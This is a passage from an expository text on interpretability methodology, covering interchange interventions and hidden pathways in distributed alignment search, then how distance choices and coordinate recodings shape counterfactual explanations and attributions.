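Jørgensen and colleagues showed with Sofia and Omar that no experiment can refute a causal model if an action counts as the right intervention only when it gives the predicted result. Every model that fits the ordinary data then passes, even one with cause and effect reversed. DAS can become circular in a similar way. Training looks for a map under which the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts, and the researcher then describes those swaps as interventions on the algorithm's variable. A network that meets Sutter and colleagues' assumptions can never fail this test if any invertible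 map is allowed, but it can fail if only orthogonal maps are allowed, as it did for the algorithm that stores the first object. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that experiments can refute a causal model only relative to assumptions about which actions count as which interventions, and that these assumptions are often left implicit in experimental protocols and background knowledge. For DAS, the restriction on the map is one of these assumptions.

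More experiments on the same network will not always make up for a missing restriction. If we added a second output to the three-unit network, such as whether a + b is greater than 10, the a + b² algorithm would still pass, because a + b², b and c together contain the same information as a, b and c. To say that the network stores a and not a + b², we need a reason to prefer one set of coordinates over the other.

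## When an intervention creates a state the network never reaches

An interchange intervention combines part of the source run's activation with the rest of the target run's, and the network may never produce that combination itself. Grant and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. For example, if the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre.

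If we pick the source and target independently and uniformly from the disc, only about 9.5 per cent of swaps land outside it. But Grant and colleagues show that the only convex shape with no such swaps is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, the range of each coordinate doesn't depend on the others, which is unlikely for units that respond to the same inputs.

Whether a swap produces a state the network never reaches also depends on the coordinates. If the natural states fill a square standing on one corner, replacing one unit's value with its value from another natural state can produce a state outside the square. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the square's sides line up with the axes, and swapping a value along one axis always produces a state inside the square.

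Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered activations in language models for three methods: mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS). Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and this reconstruction is the altered activation. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of activations has to move to match another. For all three methods, natural and altered activations were farther apart than two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, because some divergence has no effect on what a study claims.

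### Harmless and pernicious divergence

If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W, adding a change v with Wv = 0 doesn't affect the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. In the small loan network, Nora's surplus is 20 and her burden is 10. Lowering both by 25 gives −5 and −15, which no application could produce, but her score is still −20. Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless when, as here, it doesn't affect later computation. They add that whether it is harmful depends on the claim being made. The same change would mislead someone who wanted to know what the burden unit contributes by itself.

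Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. In their example, an activation of four numbers feeds three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. Mean-difference patching subtracts the average B state from the average A state, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds the result to each B state.

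| State | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the class to A, but the first does so through u₃, which is zero in every natural state. Its effect therefore provides no evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

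Grant and colleagues suggest checking a patch by moving the patched state to the nearest blend of natural A states. For the first patch this blend is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, and they take this as confirmation that the patch worked only because of the divergence. However, the second patched state has the same nearest blend, so that patch also fails the check, although the only unit it activated is one that class A uses. The network doesn't classify the blend as A even though it lies halfway between two natural A states. A mixture of two natural states, like a mixture of two photographs, may not be natural itself.

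A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value to the same circuit. The first B state normally becomes C when the context value is above 1.25, but the patch lowers that threshold to 0.75. An experiment that used only values below 0.75 would miss the change. Nobody can test every context, so they recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

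### Training swaps to stay near natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the loss that trains DAS. For each swap, they find natural activations from inputs on which the algorithm's variables have the values the swap should produce. The average of these activations is h_CL, and the extra term is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where ĥ is the patched activation and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small weight on this term reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On a synthetic task with ten classes, they trained with a version of the term that covers only the subspaces for the algorithm's variables, and left out the usual DAS loss. The distance was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and IIA was slightly higher (99.9 per cent against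 99.7).

The new loss also helped when they trained the map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Among the 30 maps they trained, those with more divergence did worse on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in IIA. The 30 maps came from three training losses, two groups of classes and five random seeds, so much of this relationship may just reflect differences between the losses.

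Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden pathway can still be active when divergence is lower. Their target also has the same problem as the blend above, because it is an average of natural states. If the variable were the class, the target for A in the three-unit circuit would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as A.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers earlier disputed whether DAS finds hidden pathways in practice. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how a subspace swap can create the variable it seems to find. Their construction combines two directions. The activation along the first differs between the source and target runs but has no effect on later layers. The activation along the second could change the output but is the same in both runs, so they call that direction dormant.

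Suppose a network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, with values x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries the signal, because the output does not depend on h₁ and h₂ is always zero. For a source input of 5 and a target input of 1, the hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). If we patch the source's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into the target state, the source's larger h₁ raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. The patch produces this output without changing h₃, by giving h₂ a nonzero value that it never has on any input.

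Makelov and colleagues report similar cases in GPT-2. Using DAS on indirect object identification, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although an earlier circuit analysis had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a common way of editing a fact in a model's weights, which could explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They argue that when one component passes a feature to another, an MLP layer between them will usually contain a misleading direction of this kind.

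They also considered that the layer might really carry the variable, in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, but thought it implausible that so many layers would do this. They still accept subspace patching in some cases. In the residual stream, they found a direction that represents the order of the names and confirmed its role with further experiments on the components that use it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and criticise the test behind it. The test keeps only the part of a direction that affects the next layer through its weights, then repeats the patch. If the effect is much smaller, the original direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the test to h₃, which both sides consider the right direction in the copying network. The output weights are (0, 2,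 1), and the part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test counts h₃ as illusory.

This result depends on the length of the remaining part. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation rescales that part to length one, and say this would make the problem worse. In fact, the rescaled patch gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test works.

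Wu and colleagues argue more convincingly that natural activations also vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, so a faithful representation may well include some of that variation. They agree that the pattern Makelov and colleagues describe will be common in MLP layers, but regard it as a fact about how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. In the MLP layers, the directions for the order of the names had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) between 0.0 and 4.2 per cent, although GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of the original prompts right. Wu and colleagues take an IIA of 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the patch moved the logit difference, which can shift without changing the answer. This is a fair objection to the claim that dormant pathways often mislead researchers.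 It doesn't justify using the swap to explain the copying network, because getting the right answer after the swap doesn't show how the network normally copies x.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

It is hard to say how often this happens in a real model, because nobody knows which successful interventions used the model's normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026) deal with this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a September preprint, by adding hidden pathways themselves. They used four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

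Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore zero on all those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u activates it. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

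- Silent: new units that write directly to the output.
- Hijack: units that drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed: units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: units that drive 128 existing neurons, each of which stays within its natural range.

After each intervention, they switched the planted units off and ran the model again. If a successful intervention then no longer produced the same answer, it had depended on the hidden pathway, and they call it a wrong-mechanism success. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including some without planted pathways.

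They then scored various warning signs by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect warning scores 1, and chance is 0.5. Two of the warnings measure distance at the patched site. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest natural activation, and local-PCA distance is the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations.

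On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. This partly reflects how strong they made the planted pathways, and a weaker pathway might need a larger change. The distances were better at identifying pathway-dependent interventions among all interventions, successful or not, scoring 0.53 to 0.84, but researchers draw their conclusions from the successful ones.

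Two other measures at the patched site were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across models and tasks. The second measure, from Grant and colleagues, adds the unnatural part of the patched activation to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. It scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

### Clamping later activity to its natural range

Liu and Chen's own test uses the MLP neurons after the patched site. They record each neuron's range in natural runs that give the same answer, excluding the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They then repeat the intervention while forcing these neurons to stay within their ranges. The warning score is how much this reduces the model's preference for its answer, divided by the size of a typical preference on natural prompts.

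In the three-unit circuit, u₃ is always 0 in natural A states, so clamping it removes the first patch's whole effect. The second patch gives u₁ a value of 0.25, which is within its natural range, so clamping leaves it unchanged. The clamping test therefore distinguishes two patches that the nearest-blend check does not.

The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models. "Visible" covers the first three kinds of pathway, which push individual units out of range. The last row uses a variant that first moves each later layer's activation onto a surface fitted through nearby natural activations.

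| Warning | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Is/are, visible | Is/are, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.43 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Fitting, then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

The good results on visible pathways follow partly from the test setup, because clamping silent units does almost the same thing as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check. The in-range pathways are a harder test, and clamping can fail on them for the same reason it fails in the disc example. Both coordinates of (1, 1) are within their natural range of −1 to 1, so clamping leaves the point outside the disc.

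Fitting a surface first helps because it can detect unnatural combinations. It raised the in-range scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the is/are task in Qwen. On the gender task it scored 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, which is close to chance. Only 6 of Qwen's 24 in-range gender configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score, so the 0.48 is uncertain.

### Optimised swaps find the planted pathways

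DAS learns its directions by rewarding the desired output, so it can learn to use a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the normal mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways, the pathways supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the gender task. On the is/are task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2, where the normal signal is strong, but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen.

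They also prevented DAS from using the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of gender examples with visible pathways, mostly through those pathways.

Penalising unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2. On the gender task, the share of successes that depended mainly on visible pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, though the success rate also fell, from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. But when DAS could not use the genuine directions, at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes still came through the planted pathways. Liu and Chen have not tried the penalty on the larger models.

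### What the clamping test finds in unmodified models

Without planted pathways, nobody knows which successes are genuine, so the test can only identify suspicious ones. Liu and Chen counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural preference. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspicious in any model and task, including indirect object identification.

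They also examined restricted DAS, which cannot use the strongest natural directions. Excluding only one of these directions and the one found by ordinary DAS left 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B, none of them suspicious. Restricted DAS can therefore succeed without any sign of a hidden pathway, perhaps because the genuine signal is spread over many directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

In Qwen, by contrast, about 30 per cent of restricted DAS's successes on the is/are task were suspicious when it excluded one or four of the strongest directions (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as were 12 to 14 per cent on the gender task. All of these came from patches at the last token and involved neurons that are normally active but had gone outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates, because later layers can compensate when one layer is clamped, which makes it hard to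 estimate how much the answer depended on the clamped activity.

The low rates elsewhere don't rule out hidden pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range ones. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that works through attention or at another position.

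Independent researchers have yet to replicate these findings. The below-chance distances on the gender task reappeared with other random seeds. But when Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and one warning's AUROC fell by 0.21. They therefore rely on averages over many configurations. The Qwen candidates and the effect of the penalty most need replication, since each comes from a single model.

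### Distance warnings in patching tools

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a library for studying reward models, already warns researchers about unnatural activations. Reward models score a language model's responses during training. The library's patching tool measures the Mahalanobis distance between the patched activation and activations from ordinary data. When the distance is large, the tool labels the divergence harmless if the patch has little effect and pernicious if the effect is large. Nadaf calls this a partial mitigation.

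Researchers also hope for a large effect when they patch the right component, so this rule may label a genuine result pernicious. It would not flag interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism but stay close to the natural states, like many of those in Liu and Chen's experiments.

A warning that a patched activation is far from natural ones is still useful for finding patches to examine, especially after zero ablation or scaling an activation to several times its original size. But neither a small nor a large distance at the patched site establishes whether the network used its usual mechanism. To find out, researchers have to follow the change through the later layers, where they still need to decide which combinations of activations count as natural.

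## Whether the data determine which inputs are similar

Checks for unnatural activations compare them with activations from ordinary data, and many methods that alter inputs also use data to define distance. Wachter's search divides each feature by its spread, and other searches use the covariance or density of the training set. If the data determined which inputs are similar, nobody would have to choose a distance. Reparametrisation, which means recording the same inputs in different coordinates, tests whether they do. Storing the logarithm of applicants' income instead of the income itself changes nothing about the applicants, so a distance that depends only on the facts about them should stay the same.

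### Two lenders and two averages

Even in fixed coordinates, the distance between two inputs depends on the data used to scale the features. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe two competing lenders that each scale features by their own training data. An extra year in the job counts as much as $5,000 of annual income for one lender and $10,000 for the other.

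Suppose both lenders use the same network, which would approve a rejected applicant who had either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. The raise is equivalent to 1.6 years in the job for the first lender and 0.8 years for the second. The first lender will therefore tell the applicant to stay in the job for another year, and the second will tell the same applicant to earn more. Barocas and colleagues call this scaling somewhat arbitrary because it has no reference point outside the data. They suggest that how hard each change would be for the applicant is a better reference point.

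American credit rules leave a similar choice open for baselines. An official interpretation gives lenders two ways to find the main reasons for a rejection. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below an average. One takes the average over applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the other takes it over all applicants. Suppose a rejected applicant gets 5 points for income and 8 for length of employment. If people who only just pass average 9 and 10 points, the main reason is income. If all applicants average 7 and 14, it is length of employment. (Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether firms actually use either method.)

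Lenders could pool their data and agree on one population. They would still have to record the pooled data in some set of coordinates.

### Recording the same applicants differently

Suppose a lender's applicants earn either $20,000 or $40,000 and owe either $8,000 or $20,000, with all four combinations equally common. Nora earns $40,000 and owes $20,000. She can get the loan by raising her income to $60,000 or cutting her debt to $10,000. The table gives the size of each change under Wachter's distance, which divides each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), and under Mahalanobis distance, which uses the covariance.

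| What the lender records | MAD: earn more | MAD: owe less | Mahalanobis: earn more | Mahalanobis: owe less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Income minus debt, and debt | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Log income and debt | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

Switching from thousands of dollars to dollars changes none of these figures, because it multiplies each change and each MAD by the same factor. But the advice based on Wachter's distance changes if the lender records income minus debt in place of income. Owing less then changes both entries, so its distance is 10/10 + 10/6 = 2.67, and earning more becomes the smaller change.

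Mahalanobis distance gives the same figures in the first two rows, and would do so for any invertible linear recoding. If a matrix A converts the old entries into the new ones, a change Δ becomes AΔ and the covariance matrix C becomes ACAᵀ. The squared distance is then

(AΔ)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(AΔ) = ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ

which no longer contains A. Taking a logarithm is not a linear map, however. In logs, going from 40 to 60 is a change of 0.405, and the standard deviation is 0.347, so the distance falls from 2 to 1.17. Both methods now advise Nora to earn more, although the first row advised her to owe less.

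Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, found the same two problems in theories that describe the brain as minimising a cost. Their "unit problem" is that quantities in different units cannot be added without a conversion rate. Normalising each quantity only replaces an arbitrary rate with an arbitrary normalising constant.

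Their "wicked-map problem" remains even without units. A mountaineer plans the steepest route by crossing the contour lines at right angles, but a wicked hotelier has supplied a sheared map, so the planned route is not the steepest one on the mountain. An accurate map of the mountain is one that matches the distances on the ground. Loan applications have no physical distances between them, so there is no comparable way to tell which map of them is right.

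The choice of coordinates can also affect the search. In one of their examples, gradient descent minimises (x − 1)² from x = 2. After a time of 0.1 at a learning rate of 1, x has reached 1.82 if the steps follow the derivative with respect to x, but 1.29 if they follow the derivative with respect to √x. Both versions end at x = 1 because there is only one minimum. When there are several, a gradient-based counterfactual search could reach a different one after a change of coordinates, even if the objective value of every input stays the same.

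Penalties on unlikely inputs have this problem too. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that methods that identify unusual inputs by their low density depend on the coordinates, even when the density estimate is perfect. Suppose the density of applicants per thousand dollars of income is 0.020 at $20,000 and 0.010 at $60,000. Multiplying by income in thousands gives the density per unit of log income, which is 0.4 at $20,000 and 0.6 at $60,000. An income of $20,000 is therefore more typical than $60,000 when income is measured in dollars, but less typical when it is measured in logs.

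### An argument from maps that preserve the distribution

For continuous features, the following derivation suggests that even a better formula could not get a usable distance from the distribution alone. The derivation combines two premises with a theorem that Michor and Vizman prove in *n-Transitivity of Certain Diffeomorphism Groups* and credit to earlier work by Boothby.

1. **Premise.** A rule computes distances from the data distribution alone, whatever the coordinates. If a smooth invertible map T turns the distribution p into q, then d_q(T(a), T(b)) = d_p(a, b) for all inputs a and b.
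2. **Premise.** The inputs have at least two continuous features, and their density is smooth and positive throughout a connected region.
3. **Theorem.** In such a region, for any two distinct points a and b and any other two distinct points a′ and b′, some smooth invertible map that preserves the distribution takes a to a′ and b to b′.
4. **Step.** Apply premise 1 to this map. Since it preserves the distribution, q is the same as p, and so d_p(a′, b′) = d_p(a, b).
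5. **Conclusion.** All pairs of distinct inputs are equally far apart, and every approved application is equally near to Nora's.

The theorem is easiest to picture when the distribution is uniform. We can often make it uniform by replacing each income with its percentile and each debt with its percentile among people with the same income. A map that preserves the distribution then moves points around without compressing them anywhere, like stirring a liquid.

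Suppose, for example, that the data fill a disc of radius 1 evenly, and we rotate each circle around the centre by an angle that depends smoothly on its radius, from zero at radius 0.5 to half a turn at radius 0.6. Each circle maps onto itself, so the data still fill the disc evenly. But the points (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0), which were 0.1 apart, are now at (0.5, 0) and (−0.6, 0), which are 1.1 apart. The lender could store applications in these rotated coordinates and convert them back before running the network, and every decision would stay the same.

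Michor and Vizman prove the theorem for any finite number of points. They show that maps of this kind can push each point a short way in any direction, independently of the others, so the maps can reach every arrangement close to the starting one. In two or more dimensions, we can move any arrangement of distinct points to any other without letting two points meet, so a series of these short pushes can reach every arrangement.

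The theorem also applies to a finite training set. With N training examples, we apply it to N + 2 points: the examples, Nora's application and one more. For any unoccupied position, some map moves the extra point there and keeps the others fixed. A rule that uses the whole training set, including its labels, must therefore treat all other inputs outside that set as equally far from Nora's.

With a single continuous feature, the data define a distance that does not depend on how the feature is coded. For income, this distance is the share of applicants whose income is between two values. Taking logarithms, or any other smooth invertible recoding, does not change that share because the same applicants stay between the two values. With several features, we could add up such shares one feature at a time. The total would not change if we took the log of income, but it would change if we replaced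 income with income minus debt, which mixes two features.

The theorem can also fail if the data lie in separate regions with nothing in between, since the distribution may then show whether two inputs belong to the same region. It also doesn't apply to features with a fixed list of values, such as words. A recoding that preserves the distribution can only swap values that are equally common, so a rule could use the difference in frequency as a distance. But that rule would treat two equally rare words as identical, whatever they mean.

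### Whether coordinates carry information

One objection is that nobody records loan applications in scrambled coordinates. Dollar amounts are meaningful, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph record neighbouring parts of a scene, so a method that ignored the original coordinates would discard useful knowledge.

This is a good reason to reject the first premise, but it also supports the main point. If dollars are the right coordinates, the distance comes from our knowledge of dollars, not from the distribution of applicants. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* reaches a similar conclusion about unusual inputs and recommends building prior knowledge into the methods explicitly.

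The objection is also stronger against stirred coordinates than against logarithms. A $20,000 raise doubles an income of $20,000 but adds only a tenth to an income of $200,000, so it is reasonable to record log income. It is also reasonable to record income minus debt. These ordinary recodings were enough to reverse Nora's advice.

A weaker requirement is that a distance should survive only some recodings:

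| Distance | Change of units | Any invertible linear map | Log of one feature | Any smooth invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled by MAD | Survives | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Mahalanobis | Survives | Survives | Changes | Changes |
| Percentiles, feature by feature | Survives | Changes | Survives | Changes |
| All distinct inputs equally far apart | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

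Using Mahalanobis distance amounts to deciding that the similarity between inputs should not depend on whether income and debt are recorded separately or as their sum and difference, but may depend on whether income is recorded in dollars or as a logarithm. Measuring distance by differences in percentiles amounts to the opposite decision. Once someone has made this decision, the scales can be estimated from the data, but the data do not determine which decision is right.

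### Measuring distance by the network's output

The network might seem a better basis for similarity than the data, since it is what we want to explain. We could measure a change to the input only by how much it changes the score. The length of a path from one input to another would be the total rise and fall in the score along it, and the distance between the inputs would be the length of the shortest path. Recoding the inputs cannot affect this distance, because each applicant keeps the same score.

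However, it does not rank the counterfactuals. Nora's score is −20, and approval requires 0. Any path to a score of 0 has a length of at least 20, and exactly 20 if the score rises steadily along it. In her network, the score rises steadily along the straight line from her application to every application that scores 0, so all of them are 20 away from hers. They include one with her debt and an income of $60,000, and one with a debt of $490,000 and an income of $1 million.

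Two applications with the same score can be at different distances from a third if every path to one of them passes through a dip in the score. If the score has to fall from −20 to −50 before it rises to 0, the path has a length of 30 + 50 = 80. The distance depends on the scores of the applications in between, but still not on how much the applicant would have to change.

*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) constructs this kind of distance for networks in general, measuring a small change to the input by its effect on the output. The result is a pseudodistance, because two different inputs with the same output can have zero distance between them. Its companion, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), follows paths of zero length to find whole sets of inputs that give the same output.

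A classifier with many classes provides slightly more information about similarity, because a counterfactual can count as nearer if it leaves the other classes' probabilities unchanged. But the probabilities add up to 1, so with ten classes they can vary in only nine independent directions. A colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers, so nearly all independent directions of change in the photograph have zero length when distance is measured by these probabilities.

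Hidden layers keep more information about the input, and some methods measure similarity by the activations of a late layer. But networks with different weights can compute the same function and give different distances. Suppose we triple the burden unit's activation in Nora's network and divide its weight in the score by three, which leaves every score the same. In the original network, the straight-line distance between activations is 20 for the change in income and 14.1 for the change in debt. In the rescaled network, the distances are 20 and 31.6, so the change in income is now nearer. Dividing each unit's activation by its spread would undo the rescaling, but the spread again depends on which applicants we use.

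Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, examines the same freedom in transformers. An attention head multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to determine which tokens to attend to. Doubling the queries and halving the keys leaves the head's behaviour unchanged, but it halves the gradient with respect to the query weights and doubles the gradient with respect to the key weights. Researchers often treat the size of such gradients as a sign of importance. Kim proves that rescaling heads in this way can put them in any order of gradient size without changing the network's outputs.

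In 66 tests on text classifiers, a median of only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three after rescaling. Kim also used the rankings to decide which heads to remove. In the most extreme of 14 such tests, the two lists of 22 heads differed in four places. One pruned model was right 94.84 per cent of the time and the other 50.92 per cent, although the models had made identical predictions before pruning. Kim chose the rescalings used in these tests. In the eight public models Kim examined, the factors needed to balance the paired weights were between 0.837 and 1.077, so the imbalance that training leaves is fairly small. Still, the rankings changed even under the mildest rescalings tested.

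Attributions for input features avoid this problem, because the gradient of the output with respect to the input depends only on the function the network computes. Rescaling a single unit doesn't change the result of attribution patching either. If we multiply an activation by three, the difference between the source and target runs triples, the gradient falls to a third, and their product stays the same.

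### Distances that survive retraining

Generative models raise a related problem, since two training runs on the same data can produce quite different latent codes. A quantity is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely under stated assumptions. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) shows that distances between codes can be identifiable even when the codes themselves are not.

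Suppose the data lie on a quarter of a circle with radius 1, and we want to compare the two halves of this arc. One decoder turns a code z between 0 and 1 into an angle of 90z degrees, and another turns it into 45(z + z²) degrees. Both can produce exactly the same points. The midpoint of the arc has the code 0.5 with the first decoder and about 0.618 with the second. By straight-line distance between codes, the halves are equally long with the first decoder, but have lengths of about 0.618 and 0.382 with the second. If we instead measure along the arc, as the pull-back distance does, each half has a length of about 0.785 with both decoders.

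The proof of Syrota and colleagues extends this to surfaces of any dimension under four assumptions:

- The latent codes fill a bounded region that includes its edges.
- Different codes produce different outputs.
- Any small change to a code changes the output at a nonzero rate.
- All the decoders under comparison can produce the same set of outputs.

Two decoders that fit the same distribution then describe the same surface in different coordinates, so a path along that surface has the same length in both. Straight-line distance between codes is identifiable only if the model is restricted to flat surfaces.

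However, like any pull-back distance, these lengths depend on how we measure distance between observations. If we count a horizontal movement as three times as long as a vertical one, the two halves of the arc have lengths of about 1.19 and 2.15, again in both models. The lengths are identifiable under either measure, but the halves are equal only under the original one.

Syrota and colleagues recognise that a distance can be identifiable and still reveal little about similarity. Their example is the rule that puts all distinct codes at a distance of 1, which is also the rule that remained at the end of the argument about maps that preserve the distribution. They accept that the choice of distance between observations directly affects the result, but reply that most data come with units of measurement, which make the choice much easier. This is partly right, because units rule out treating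 a dollar like a year. But they don't determine whether to use dollars or log dollars, and knowing the unit of pixel brightness doesn't make straight-line distance between photographs a good measure of how alike two faces look.

To test the theory, they trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. They did this for images of three handwritten digits from MNIST, using a model that met all four assumptions, and for photographs of faces from CelebA, using an ordinary VAE, which may produce the same output from different codes.

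The distances along the surface varied less for both the digits (t = −8.64) and the faces (t = −22.33). The null hypothesis was that these distances vary less, so the reported p-values, both 1.00, mean that the results gave no reason to reject it. The pairs all come from the same 30 models and so are not independent, which probably inflates the t-statistics. The experiment shows that distances along the surface are more reproducible, but it can't show that they match what anyone means by similarity. In the example of faces that Syrota and colleagues display, the images along the two kinds of path look very much alike.

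### Finding which attributions are zero

Some attributions are also identifiable, at least in whether they are zero. In *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025) study recordings that change over time, such as the activity of many neurons in a brain. They assume that hidden factors, such as an animal's position, generate the recordings, and try to find which factors affect which neurons.

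The method trains an encoder that turns each recording into estimates of the factors. Contrastive learning makes the encoder give similar outputs for pairs of recordings that belong together, such as those adjacent in time, and different outputs for other pairs. The loss also penalizes the squared size of the encoder's Jacobian J, which keeps the encoder's outputs from depending on the recordings more than necessary. Inverting J (or taking its pseudo-inverse if it isn't square) gives the effect of each factor on each neuron.

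Schneider and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this matrix has zeros exactly where a factor has no effect. Zeros are easier to recover than the sizes of effects, because measuring a factor in different units rescales its nonzero effects but leaves an effect of zero unchanged. Mixing two factors can destroy the zeros, so to keep the factors separate, the theorem also assumes that each factor depends only on its own previous value and that different combinations of factors produce different recordings.

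In tests on artificial data, the complete method distinguished connected from unconnected pairs with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent. The AUROC was 87.9 per cent without the penalty on J, and 86.9 per cent with integrated gradients applied to the same regularised encoder. The artificial data satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so these tests show that the method works with limited data when the assumptions hold, but not whether real recordings meet them.

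This method still relies on assumptions about similarity. The theorem supposes that a factor's next value is more likely to be near its present one than far from it, by a measure of closeness that is part of the model. The order of the recordings also provides information that a collection of separate loan applications lacks. The method trains its own encoder to study how the data arose, so it can't explain a network that a lender already has.

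### Counterfactuals that experiments cannot settle

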